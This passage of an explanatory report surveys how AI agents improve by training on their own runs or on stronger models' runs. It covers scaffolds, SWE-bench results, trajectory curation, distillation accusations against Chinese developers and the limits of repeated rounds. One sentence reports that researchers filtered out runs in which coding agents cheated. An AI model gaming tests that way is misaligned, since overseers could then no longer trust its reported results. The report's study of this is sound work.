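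With the rules, Shi and colleagues' larger model scored 17.6 points higher on ALFWorld and 20.8 points higher on WebShop than with ordinary reinforcement learning using GRPO. RLOO, another ordinary method, did better than GRPO with the same model, and the lead over RLOO was smaller, at 11.2 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on WebShop. For the smaller model, the WebShop gain of 3.5 points was well within the variation between runs.

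Some of the improvement also came from a warm-up in which the model trained on demonstrations of how to apply written rules. The smaller model beat GRPO by 12.9 points on ALFWorld. The warm-up followed by reinforcement learning without rules accounted for 5.7 of those points, and the rules added the other 7.1. Without the warm-up, the model trained with rules reached only 47.9%, 20 points worse than GRPO. A model of this size apparently has to learn how to apply rules before it can benefit from them.

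The AutoScaffold experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that too much help can also waste effort. A model with 1.5 billion weights scored 93.9% on ALFWorld after training with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 86.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning. It received no advice during the test. The gains were smaller on questions that require a search engine (4.0 points) and on competition mathematics (1.4 to 2.0 points). The model being trained generated all the runs, but GPT-5.5 diagnosed its mistakes, so this is only partly training on a model's own runs.

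In the standard version, the learner saw the shared advice for a type of task in at most half of its practice on that type. When Zhang and colleagues gave it the advice every time, it scored 86.0% in the unaided test, slightly below the model that had received no advice. They attribute this to a lack of practice at working without advice.

The shortfall of 0.7 points is too small to prove that constant help does harm. The 86.7% comes from an earlier paper, while Zhang and colleagues calculate their own score as a plain average over six types of chore. The earlier paper's six scores average 84.6%, which would put constant help slightly ahead. By either calculation, constant help lost most of the benefit. Zhong and colleagues got a similar result when they made their model use the top-scoring advice even if its score was negative. Success on ALFWorld fell from 94.8% to 85.8%, almost exactly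 the level of ordinary reinforcement learning.

So the scaffold in which a model performs best today isn't necessarily the best one to train it in. To make the gain last, a team has to decide which tasks need help and withdraw that help as the model improves. This takes more work than recording an existing agent's runs and training on the successful ones, but software can make the decisions, as it did in all three experiments.

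### Repairing software without a teacher

Software repair is closer to paid work than household chores in a text simulation are. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a software repair agent without using a stronger model. They started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion weights, inside a scaffold modelled on SWE-agent. Before this training, it solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench.

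Their first stage was rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The model attempted each of 7,249 training tasks ten times, and the 6,548 runs that passed the tests, about 9%, became the training set. The team masked any step in which the model issued a badly formed command. One pass through this data raised success to 20.5%.

Reinforcement learning, with more than a hundred rounds of fresh attempts, then raised success to 35.7%, and to 39.0% after the team doubled the length of text the model could handle and gave it more steps per task. Success also rose on two sets of newer bug reports that the team had kept out of training, from 14.5% to 35.0% on one and from 14.6% to 31.7% on the other.

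Much of the early improvement may have been fairly superficial. The original model struggled mainly because it didn't follow the scaffold's instructions and wrote commands in the wrong format. A model that already uses its tools properly would have less to gain from this kind of training.

Golubev and colleagues counted how many bugs the agent solved at least once in ten attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, training raised this from 31.0% to 58.4%. The increase looks like new ability, but it could also be greater reliability, because a model that keeps getting its commands wrong could easily fail ten times on a bug it understands. The result differs from the one on Chaudhry's counting puzzles, where training added nothing once the original model had 64 attempts, but ten attempts are far fewer than 64.

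Training gave the model most of the benefit of amplifying it with a tenfold search, and on one test more than all of it. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model solved more bugs in a single attempt (39.0%) than the original did in ten attempts with a perfect judge picking the best one (31.0%). On the newer bug reports, it came close to the original's ten-attempt scores, with 35.0% against 40.0% and 31.7% against 36.6%. The experiment used the same scaffold before, during and after training, so it does not show how the model would do with simpler tools.

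Two other software agents trained without a stronger teacher improved by very different amounts. In Golubev and colleagues' summary, DeepSWE, with 32 billion weights, rose from 23.0% to 42.2% on the same benchmark. SkyRL-Agent, with 14 billion, rose only from 18.0% to 21.6%.

Results from 2024 are much worse. Pan and colleagues first trained a model with 32 billion weights on 491 successful runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then solved 15.3% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier bug reports. They had this trained model attempt each of their tasks six times and collected 868 successful runs. When they retrained the original model on both sets of runs together, its score fell to 8.7%.

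Pan and colleagues got better results with a second scaffold, which leads the model through fixed stages and leaves it less to plan. After two rounds of training on its own successful runs, a model with 7 billion weights improved from 7.0% to 10.0%. The version with 32 billion weights improved from 19.0% to 19.7%, a difference of two bug reports out of 300, and gained nothing in the second round. The team attributed the limited gains to the restrictive scaffold and the simple training method, and suggested using reinforcement learning or a stronger starting model.

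Golubev and colleagues' result supports that diagnosis. Filtered fine-tuning added 9 points and reinforcement learning added another 18.5, though they also had a larger model and three times as many tasks. *ROSS* (2026) proposes another way to improve on plain filtering, which is to train only on the useful parts of the model's successful runs.

### Own-run training in model developers' recipes

None of these experiments began with the best model of its day. They show that a model can improve a lot by training on its own runs, but not that this training can beat the best existing results. Golubev and colleagues' model rose from 11% to 39%, which only brought it level with DeepSeek-V3-0324, a much larger open model that scored 39.6% with the same tools. Another large open model, a 2025 version of Qwen3, scored 46.9%.

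Developers nevertheless routinely train general-purpose models on the models' own runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning one model, then using reinforcement learning to turn copies of it into specialists in seven areas, including code, tool use and agentic reasoning. The developers then distil the specialists back into a single general model, a step they call self-distillation, and credit the whole framework with "consistent self-improvement".

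Three reports from November 2026 describe variations on this plan. *InfiX-V1* (2026) also trains specialists by reinforcement learning and uses them as teachers for one combined model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two experts, one trained on long tasks such as software engineering, web search and professional work, and the other on alignment. A final model learns from both by on-policy distillation. *K2-Horizon* (2026) trains experts in five areas, including search, tool use and knowledge work, but merges their weights directly instead of using distillation.

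The Beam recipe uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for much the same purposes as Golubev and colleagues did. A short phase of fine-tuning teaches the agentic expert the format for answers and tool calls, along with some initial reasoning habits. Large-scale reinforcement learning then develops its abilities.

These recipes are also hard to classify as either learning from one's own runs or learning from a stronger teacher. A coding specialist is better at coding than the general model it teaches, so the last step is distillation from a stronger model. But in the Step 3.5 Flash recipe, the specialist began as a copy of the same model and improved through its own attempts, so a frontier developer could do this without anyone else's model.

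A model tends to gain more from learning from a better model, where one exists, than from its own outputs. *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning* (2026) compares both methods on a model with 1.7 billion weights. Training the model on its own filtered answers generally improved it less on new tasks than training it on a teacher's reasoning, and its performance on an older task held up about equally well either way.

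## What changes when the runs come from a stronger model?

Training a model on a stronger model's runs mostly spreads ability that already exists, while training a model on its own runs can raise the highest level of ability available. Suppose the best coding model solves 80% of a set of bug reports. Training a small model on the best model's runs might raise the small model's score from 20% to 60%, but the best available score would still be 80%. If the best model instead improved from 80% to 85% by learning from its own runs, that would be an ability no model had before.

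In principle, a student can outperform its teacher. A developer who samples several runs per task and keeps only the successes gives the student better examples than the teacher produces on average. The student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths, or match its teacher first and then continue with reinforcement learning on its own runs.

The spread of capabilities matters to regulators even if no student overtakes its teacher, because a dangerous ability is harder to control when ten companies have it than when one does. The student's counted training compute may also be far lower than the teacher's, unless the law adds the teacher's compute to the student's total.

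### What students gain from the open data sets

Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) is a collection of 258,134 coding runs, 155,144 of which passed the tests. The teacher was Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model with 480 billion weights. It attempted each of 51,201 tasks four or eight times inside OpenHands, taking up to 100 steps per attempt. Together AI trained Qwen3-32B, which has a fifteenth as many weights, on only the successful runs, and the trained model solved 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified. A student with 4 billion weights reached 43.0%. Together AI estimates that generating the runs cost $130,000.

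It is less clear how much the larger student improved. Together AI reports an improvement of 23%. If that means percentage points, the student started at about 36%. But DeepSWE, which also began as Qwen3-32B, started at 23.0%, and with that starting score the gain would be 36 points.

*OPEN-SWE-TRACES* (Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar collection from NVIDIA, with 207,489 runs in nine programming languages. One teacher, MiniMax-M2.5, reasoned in writing as it worked, and the other, Qwen3.5-122B, acted without written reasoning. The main student was Qwen3-Coder-30B, which has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token. It scored 51.6% on SWE-bench Verified before training and 61.7% afterwards. MiniMax scored 80.2% and Qwen3.5 scored 72.0%, so the student closed about a third of the gap to MiniMax and about half the gap to Qwen3.5.

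A weaker student gained much more. Ahmad and colleagues trained both Qwen3-Coder-30B and a general-purpose model of the same size on the Qwen3.5 runs. Inside OpenHands, the coding model rose from 51.6% to 57.0%, and the general model from 22.0% to 56.0%. The gap shrank from almost 30 points to one, as one would expect if the training mainly helps a student catch up. The final gap was larger in SWE-agent, where the coding model finished at 60.6% and the general model at 53.2%.

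### A worn-out benchmark

SWE-bench Verified is no longer a very useful measure of strong models. In Ahmad and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.5 all score between 80.0% and 80.9%. Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

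This makes students look closer to their teachers than they are. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several languages, NVIDIA's student improved from 28.4% to 36.8%, while its teachers scored 55.4% and 53.6%. The student reached 77% of MiniMax's score on the old benchmark but only 66% on the harder one.

A teacher that saw the solution to a benchmark problem during its own training could also pass it on to the student through its runs. Together AI removed training tasks that shared a code version or a problem description with the benchmark, but this filtering can't remove what either model had already learned.

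A high score on one benchmark can also fail to carry over to another. Scale-SWE-Agent, another student of about 30 billion weights, was trained on some 71,000 runs, all in Python. It reportedly scored 64.0% on SWE-bench Verified, higher than NVIDIA's student. On SWE-bench Pro, it failed so many tasks that Ahmad and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful score. Comparing one student before and after training is safer than comparing different students, because the benchmark's faults affect both scores.

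### Is it the teacher, the scaffold or the extra training?

A student may improve because its teacher is skilled, because it has practised using a particular scaffold, or because it has had more training on code, which might help no matter which model wrote the runs. Comparing published students doesn't separate these causes. The table below combines Together AI's list of teachers with scores that Ahmad and colleagues collected. SWE-Gym is Pan and colleagues' project, SERA is Shen and colleagues', and R2E-Gym is another early data set.

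| Data set | Teacher | Runs kept | Student began as | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 20.6% |
| R2E-Gym | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3,231 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 34.4% |
| SERA | GLM-4.6 | 25,224 | Qwen3-32B | 54.2% |
| CoderForge | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 155,144 | Qwen3-32B | 59.4% |

The score nearly triples from top to bottom, but the number of runs also grows 300-fold, the teacher changes, and from halfway down the student starts from a newer model.

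A proper test would train one copy of a student model on a stronger teacher's runs and another copy on the same number of the student's own runs, all in the same scaffold. The difference in the copies' performance would measure the teacher's contribution. Testing both copies in an unfamiliar scaffold would show how much of the gain came from familiarity with the original one. None of the experiments here does all of this, but several do part of it.

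Extra training doesn't seem to help much by itself. In *SWE-Prime*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three models of about 30 billion weights on roughly 3,200 randomly chosen successful runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B. One model improved by 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the other two got worse. The two models from the Qwen family also took about 50% more steps per task than before, apparently because they had learned to produce long runs like the teacher's without gaining its ability to complete the tasks.

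Practice with the scaffold may explain much of the improvement when the student starts out weak. When JetBrains Research trained a student only on the teacher's failed runs, the student's score rose from 7.0% to an average of 28.5%, compared with 30.9% for training on the same number of successful runs. About nine-tenths of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the teacher fixing the bug. A student can still learn from a failed run how to issue commands, find the relevant file and run the tests. Golubev and colleagues' model, which had no stronger teacher, also began by learning to format its commands.

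Most of what students learn seems to carry over between similar scaffolds. Ahmad and colleagues trained students on runs from either OpenHands or SWE-agent and tested them in both. Students scored 0.7 to 4.6 points lower in the scaffold they hadn't trained in, a small loss compared with most of the gains from training.

A teacher's score doesn't reliably predict how useful its runs are for training. Ahmad and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-Coder-30B on MiniMax's runs and another on Qwen3.5's. MiniMax is the stronger teacher on both benchmarks, but its student scored lower, with 56.3% against 60.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 32.5% against 34.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The written reasoning may be the cause, since Ahmad and colleagues suspect students need more training before they can reason usefully for themselves.

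Another model can also help without writing any of the runs. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed several next steps, and a separate judge model that could see the correct patch chose among them. Only runs that passed the tests went into the training set. The resulting model fixed more bugs than one trained on runs selected by the tests alone. Every action in the training data was the model's own, so classifying training only by whether the runs came from the model itself or from a stronger teacher leaves out the judge's contribution.

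### More runs or better ones?

At small scales, adding more runs helps more than choosing better ones. Han (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning*, compared ways of choosing training runs for a model with 7 billion weights. Models of that size solve only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified, so Han measured how well the model predicted the teacher's words in runs kept out of training. Going from 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen runs cut the prediction error by 12.6%, and going to 2,000 cut it by another 6.5%. Choosing only successful runs for a set of 500 made no measurable difference.

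Han also ranked successful runs by quality, favouring those with few repeated errors and few wasted steps. Training on the best runs instead of random ones lowered the error by less than 1% at the two smaller data sizes, but by 3.6% at 2,000 runs. Han treats this as an early sign that quality matters more as the data grows. However, the test runs used for the 3.6% figure were the top tenth by the same quality score. On randomly chosen test runs, the two students' errors were almost identical, at 0.3943 and 0.3939. The gain may only reflect that a student is best at predicting the kind of run it trained on.

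Results differ on whether training on failed runs helps a model solve more bugs. Ahmad and colleagues' model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified when trained on their whole collection of runs, and 57.7% when trained on only the 65,244 successful ones. On a multilingual benchmark, the scores were 57.1% and 49.6%. But in JetBrains Research's experiment, adding failed runs to successful ones lowered the score unless the team masked the mistakes. One likely reason for the difference is that Ahmad and colleagues had already removed runs in which the agent ran out of steps, cheated or kept misusing its tools, so the remaining failures were of better quality. Their full collection was also three times the size of the successful part, and the extra languages and tasks could have outweighed the mistakes.

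Zheng and colleagues tested careful selection on a larger scale. They scored 32,161 successful runs on five criteria:

- whether the agent looked at the code before editing it and tested it afterwards
- how often its tool calls worked
- whether it repeated the same call
- whether it found the answer in the project's version history
- whether its patch was larger than necessary

They kept the best tenth, spread across different types of issue. Another model, which could see the correct patch, then graded each stretch of related steps from 0 to 10. The training software masked stretches that scored below 7. The table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified.

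| Training data | Qwen3-30B | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 40.4% | 44.8% |
| Random tenth | 26.6% | 39.6% | 41.2% |
| All successful runs | 36.8% | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| Best tenth, whole runs | 34.6% | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Best tenth, weak stretches masked | 39.6% | 51.4% | 53.2% |

Selecting whole runs gave about the same results as the full set with a tenth of the data, and masking the weak stretches added another 3 to 8 points. The 53.2% is somewhat inflated, because Zheng and colleagues chose their settings by testing that model on that benchmark. With a cut-off of 5 or 9 instead of 7, the model scored about 47%, below its score with the full set. Scores also vary by chance. JetBrains Research found that two test runs of the same model could differ by as much as 4.8 points, more than the method's lead over the full set for either Qwen model. But the method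 also beat the full set for all three models on SWE-bench Pro, where Zheng and colleagues hadn't tuned the settings, so the advantage is probably real.

Masking depends on finding the right steps. *SWE-Lego* (2026) describes a simple rule that masks actions followed by an error message, except when the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests. The rule added more than 2 points. JetBrains Research used Claude 4 Sonnet to find harmful steps, but a manual check showed that the model caught only 28% of them. Masking the flagged steps helped with failed runs but lowered the score from 32.2% to 29.4% with successful runs.

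Good selection reduces the compute needed for training updates but not for generating the runs. The teacher produced 67,074 runs, including failures, so Zheng and colleagues' best tenth contains about one of every 21 runs generated.

### Runs from closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their best models but keep the weights private. A paying customer can still save the outputs and train a model on them, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict doing this to build a competing model.

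In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training their models on Claude's outputs. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, the campaigns targeted agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. DeepSeek also allegedly had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write out the reasoning behind finished answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

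Together AI used 15.64 million model calls to produce the 258,134 runs in its CoderForge collection, about 61 per run. If each exchange Anthropic reported was one call, then at that rate MiniMax's 13 million would amount to about 215,000 coding runs, almost as many as in CoderForge, and DeepSeek's 150,000 to about 2,500. An exchange might instead mean a whole conversation, which would make the totals far larger.

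Anthropic's later counts are much higher. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the company attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and more than 23 million to Moonshot AI. In October, Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the data available to distillers by 90% to 99%.

The US government made similar accusations on 8 September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They also called DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

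The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September, so DeepSeek can't have used it to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as "groundless and legally unsound". *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reports that American and Chinese officials had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper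 for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distil American models. Anthropic also says that distillation is a legitimate method in general, and that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models.

### How much of the narrowing gap does it explain?

Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic takes a position somewhere in between, saying the advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Each side has an interest in its answer. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes Chinese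 developers look less dependent on American technology than they are. Chinese developers would prefer credit for their own work. The number of exchanges can't settle the question, because it shows how much data a company collected but not how much the data improved its models.

The open experiments suggest that both accounts are partly true. NVIDIA's general-purpose student gained 34 points from a stronger model's runs, so distillation can quickly supply much of a skill that a model lacks. But the student that already coded well gained only about 5 points from the same runs, and the accused companies' models are closer to that case. The student's quality matters too. After training on the same collection, Together AI's 32-billion-weight student finished 16 points above the one with 4 billion weights, and access to Claude doesn't give a developer a larger model to start from.

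Capability also flows from Chinese models to American ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. NVIDIA's student learned partly from MiniMax-M2.5, and the US agencies accuse MiniMax of using Claude to improve its earlier M2 model. If they are right, some of Claude's coding ability may have reached an American company's model through a Chinese one.

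In 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used them to help train a Qwen model. The team warned that relying too heavily on this method, called distillation, could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by more advanced companies.

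## What stays in the scaffold, and why do repeated rounds level off?

Training moves written advice into a model's weights fairly well. The agents that Zhong and colleagues trained kept their gains after the advice was removed, and Ye and colleagues' model did better with one plain tool than it had inside specialised scaffolds. But a scaffold may also run a long search, keep track of dozens of partial solutions or execute code, and a model that trains on the records of this work doesn't necessarily learn to do it alone. Even when a model does learn, each further round tends to add less, and in several experiments the gains stop after two or three rounds.

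### Searches that are too big for the student

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) measures how much of a search a model can learn to do itself. The researchers began with tiny models of about 680,000 weights and two puzzles. In one, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four types, and every bracket must close properly. The other is Sokoban on a five-by-five grid, where a player pushes a box onto a target.

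The experiments used two scaffolds. In the first, which backtracks, the model proposes a step, a verifier estimates the chance of still finishing correctly, and the scaffold may undo the step if it lowers that chance. If a step halves the chance, the scaffold undoes it about half the time. The second, A* search, keeps a list of the positions it has reached and continues from the most promising one, trying only the two moves that the model rates most likely.

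The students were models of the same size that had to write out the whole search themselves, including dead ends. A* search solved 99% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles and 98% of a set with longer solutions, but students that trained only on search records did worse than the original model without search. Students that started from the original model and trained on a mixture of search records and ordinary solutions stayed near its level. Gai and colleagues tried twenty times as many records, longer training and harder puzzles, but the gap hardly changed.

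Larger students, with up to about eight times as many weights, did better and overtook the backtracking scaffold on Sokoban. A larger student cut the gap with A* search from 65 points to 13, but no student closed it.

Writing out more steps also helped. In an arithmetic task with 20 operations, a model that wrote only the first few steps before answering did far worse than the same model in a scaffold. It matched the scaffolded model once it wrote 19 or all 20 steps.

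A student may not need to be bigger to learn a simple enough scaffold. Gai and colleagues tested a scaffold that deletes the last four brackets whenever a verifier spots a mistake. A same-size student learned to do this itself and improved from 94.7% to 97.0%, against 99.6% for the scaffold with a perfect verifier. The starting score was so close to the scaffold's that it was hard to tell success from failure. When the bracket types appeared in unfamiliar proportions, the student improved from 65.0% to 67.7%, while the scaffold reached 87.3%.

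### The same gap in competition mathematics

Gai and colleagues then moved to a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a scaffold called Branching. In its largest version, the model writes 64 independent solutions to a problem. It then reads them four at a time and writes a new solution from each group. It repeats this step, leaving 16 solutions, then 4, then 1. With 85 model calls per problem, this version solved 43.6% of problems, compared with about 31% for a single call.

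The student trained on transcripts that led to a correct answer and had to produce the attempts and the final solution in one go. It levelled off near 36%, keeping roughly two-fifths of the scaffold's gain. It kept most of the gain when trees had only a few calls, but its performance collapsed with the deepest trees.

The student's size seems to have limited it more than the training method did. Gai and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Raising the rank, which sets how many weights LoRA adds, improved the student by only 2.2 points, and training every weight in the model also made little difference. A larger student, with 4 billion weights, outperformed the scaffolded teacher.

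That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. A model with 4 billion weights is probably better at mathematics before it is trained on any transcripts, so its score doesn't prove that it absorbed the search. The result is also of little use to a developer whose best model is already its largest, because the developer would have to train a bigger one first.

Some searches are too long to fit into a training example. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-weight model built to write olympiad proofs, improves from 40.0% to 56.9% on a benchmark of such proofs when run inside a scaffold that uses 22 times as many tokens, or about 1.5 million per run. Gai and colleagues tried smaller Branching trees on the same model and found no clear gain until they went from trees of five to seven calls to a tree of 40. That tree used about 1.4 million tokens per run, and the model can take in only 262,000. A developer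 could train on the winning path alone, but the training data would then leave out how the search rejected the losing ones.

### Finding a route and checking a street

Gai and colleagues also prove that, under a widely believed assumption, this kind of student cannot learn to do some searches however long it trains. For example, on a map of one-way streets, a model needs only one look to check whether a street runs directly from one junction to another, but it has to combine many looks to decide whether any route leads from A to B.

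A scaffold can answer the route question using a model that only checks single streets. The scaffold marks every junction one street away from A, then every junction two streets away, and continues until it finds no new ones. For *N* junctions, this takes at most *N*<sup>2</sup> checks and a few marks per junction on a notepad.

The student gets the map and has to answer without the notepad. Most of today's language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer can solve in one pass only problems in the class TC<sup>0</sup>, which circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. The route question is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which a machine with very little memory could solve if it always guessed the right next step. Most complexity theorists believe, without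 proof so far, that TC<sup>0</sup> does not contain all of NL. If they are right, no student of this kind can answer the route question correctly on every map.

A short chain of thought doesn't help. If the student may write about log *n* steps for a map description of length *n*, the number of different texts it could write grows only polynomially with *n*. A fixed-depth circuit could check all of them in parallel, so the student is still inside TC<sup>0</sup>. With 1,000 junctions, the map has a million entries and log<sub>2</sub> *n* is about 20. The theorem then covers a student that writes some fixed multiple of 20 steps, while the search may need up to a million checks.

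The proof doesn't cover a student that writes at length, and current reasoning models write thousands of words before they answer. Given enough room, a model can carry out the search in its written reasoning, much as the scaffold does on its notepad, but this takes extra inference on every task. In that case, training removes the external software but keeps most of the computation. The theorem also shows only that the student fails on some maps as the maps grow larger, so it can't predict how a particular model will do on ordinary bug reports.

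The experiments are limited in a similar way, because Gai and colleagues switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode and used only imitation, not reinforcement learning. A model trained to reason at length might learn more of the same search. Their results explain why a same-size student can fall short of its scaffold. They also fit the contrast with Zhong and colleagues, whose scaffold supplied a page of advice and no search.

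### What only a tool can supply

*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) proves a different limit, for models that work without tools. The proof uses a function that assigns each input a random string of *m* bits. A model that can call the function always gets the right string, while a model that only writes text has to guess and succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, which is effectively zero for 256 bits.

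Real functions of this sort follow published rules, so a model could in principle work through them step by step in prose. Lin and Xu's second argument is that this would take too many words. A model needs only a few dozen tokens to write a program that runs a check on ten million numbers. Doing the same checks in prose would overflow any model's input. Training can teach a model when to write the program, but a computer still has to run it.

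The same is true of live data and new test results. A well-trained coding agent may predict that its patch will pass the tests, and often be right, but only running them shows whether it does.

Developers sometimes leave abilities outside the weights on purpose. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes methods that do this and methods that train abilities into the weights. MAGDi records a discussion among several models as a graph of right and wrong steps and trains a student model on the graph, so that the student can work without the discussion. AgentDistill packages a stronger agent's abilities as tools that a small model calls, with no change to the small model's weights. Such a tool can pass its own tests and still fail in use because the small model gives it the wrong arguments.

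### Why later rounds add less

Gains have shrunk over repeated rounds in quite different fields. *OptProver* (2026), on a model that writes machine-checked proofs, reports a sharp rise in the first round of expert iteration and smaller rises afterwards. In *Tool-R0* (2026), where agents invent their own practice tasks for using tools, the smaller models usually peaked around the third round and then stalled or slipped slightly. The website agents that He and colleagues used for comparison leveled off after two or three rounds, although their own agent was still improving at the fifth.

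Adding more tasks of the same kind raises the final score only slightly. *SWE-growth* (2026) describes a coding student model that improves through rounds of self-play under a fixed teacher. With 101 source tasks, the student reached 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro before progress stopped. With 1,000 tasks, it trained for more rounds and reached 33.3%.

One cause is that tasks the model never solves contribute no training data, and after each round they make up a larger share of the tasks still worth learning. Search can recover some of them. *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026) trained models until they stopped improving, then collected the problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. A procedure that starts from 16 of the failed attempts at each problem and develops each attempt for up to four rounds solved 147 of these problems.

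Feedback on failed runs can also produce more successes to train on. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes software that uses an evaluator's comments to revise each rejected run up to five times. The share of accepted runs rose from 9.4% to 28.1% for algorithmic tasks and from 26.6% to 50.9% for software tasks. Some revisions changed how and when the agent received information about the task, so some of these successes were easier to achieve than they would have been without the revisions. Even so, the gains from training on them levelled off later than the gains from training on the source tasks.

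Successful runs also come to resemble one another. In the one-in-five example, two rounds of copying the successes would cut the share of runs that try a direct fix, without first reproducing the bug, from half to 2%. This raises the average success rate, but suppose a few bugs can't be reproduced on the agent's machine and can only be fixed directly. The model would try the direct fix on those bugs one twenty-fifth as often. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) gives this as a reason not to train a theorem prover on every proof step that works, since the prover soon stagnates and its proofs lose variety.

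Small copying errors add up over long runs. A student with a 99% chance of making the right choice at each step gets through 50 steps without a slip 61% of the time. With a 95% chance per step, it does so only 8% of the time. It may still succeed after a slip if it has learned how to recover.

Errors can also add up across rounds, because each round's student produces the next round's training data. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked this over three cycles in *ReSAIL*. Their agents did household tasks in ALFWorld and wrote summaries of their experience. The teacher was the model with a summary in its context, and the student was the same model without it. The table shows success rates on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks for a model with 8 billion weights, which started at 57.0%.

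| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on successful runs | 60.4% | 61.2% | 63.8% |
| Learning from the model with summaries (OEL) | 66.7% | 61.7% | 41.4% |
| OEL with Jin and colleagues' corrections | 70.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |

OEL, an existing method, gained more than plain filtering in the first cycle but finished well below the untrained model. Jin and colleagues gave successive versions of a smaller model the same tasks and summaries, and found that later versions were worse at using the summaries. Learning to work without summaries had damaged the model's ability to benefit from them, so the teacher got worse with each cycle.

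Their first correction concentrates training on the steps where the summary most changes the model's predictions. The second penalises the model if its behaviour with a summary drifts from the previous teacher's. On familiar tasks, with the smaller model, step selection alone gave 66.4%, 69.0% and then 50.5%, while the penalty alone gave 52.9%, 55.2% and 64.3%. Step selection made the first gains larger, and the penalty prevented the later fall. So the collapse isn't inevitable, at least over three short cycles. Plain filtering avoided the worst of the collapse but gained little, and on a crafting game it ended at 58.7%, below its starting point of 64.0%.

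Models also lose old skills. He and colleagues saw drops of up to 1.2 points on some tasks their original model could already do. In a first trial, mixing in some earlier runs removed most of the loss. In *SWE-growth*, the student with 1,000 software tasks scored 16.1% on TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, compared with 17.7% for the student with 400.

An average score can stay flat despite a lot of this turnover. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), the researchers lengthened the stretch of each run that their model trained on, and its overall score stopped rising. Of 34 tasks, 11 had improved, adding 18 successes, and 13 had got worse, losing 19.

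One remedy is to keep the better data and throw away the model that produced it. Whenever progress stops, the theorem-proving team regenerates and prunes the data, then trains again from an early version of the model. *AREX* (2026) reports a preliminary test of the same idea for web research. A fresh copy of the base model scored 57.1% on the benchmark BrowseComp after training on runs by a partly trained agent, compared with 52.3% after training on the original runs. The researchers caution that such runs may pass on the agent's biases and failures, or amplify them.

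### New abilities or better reliability?

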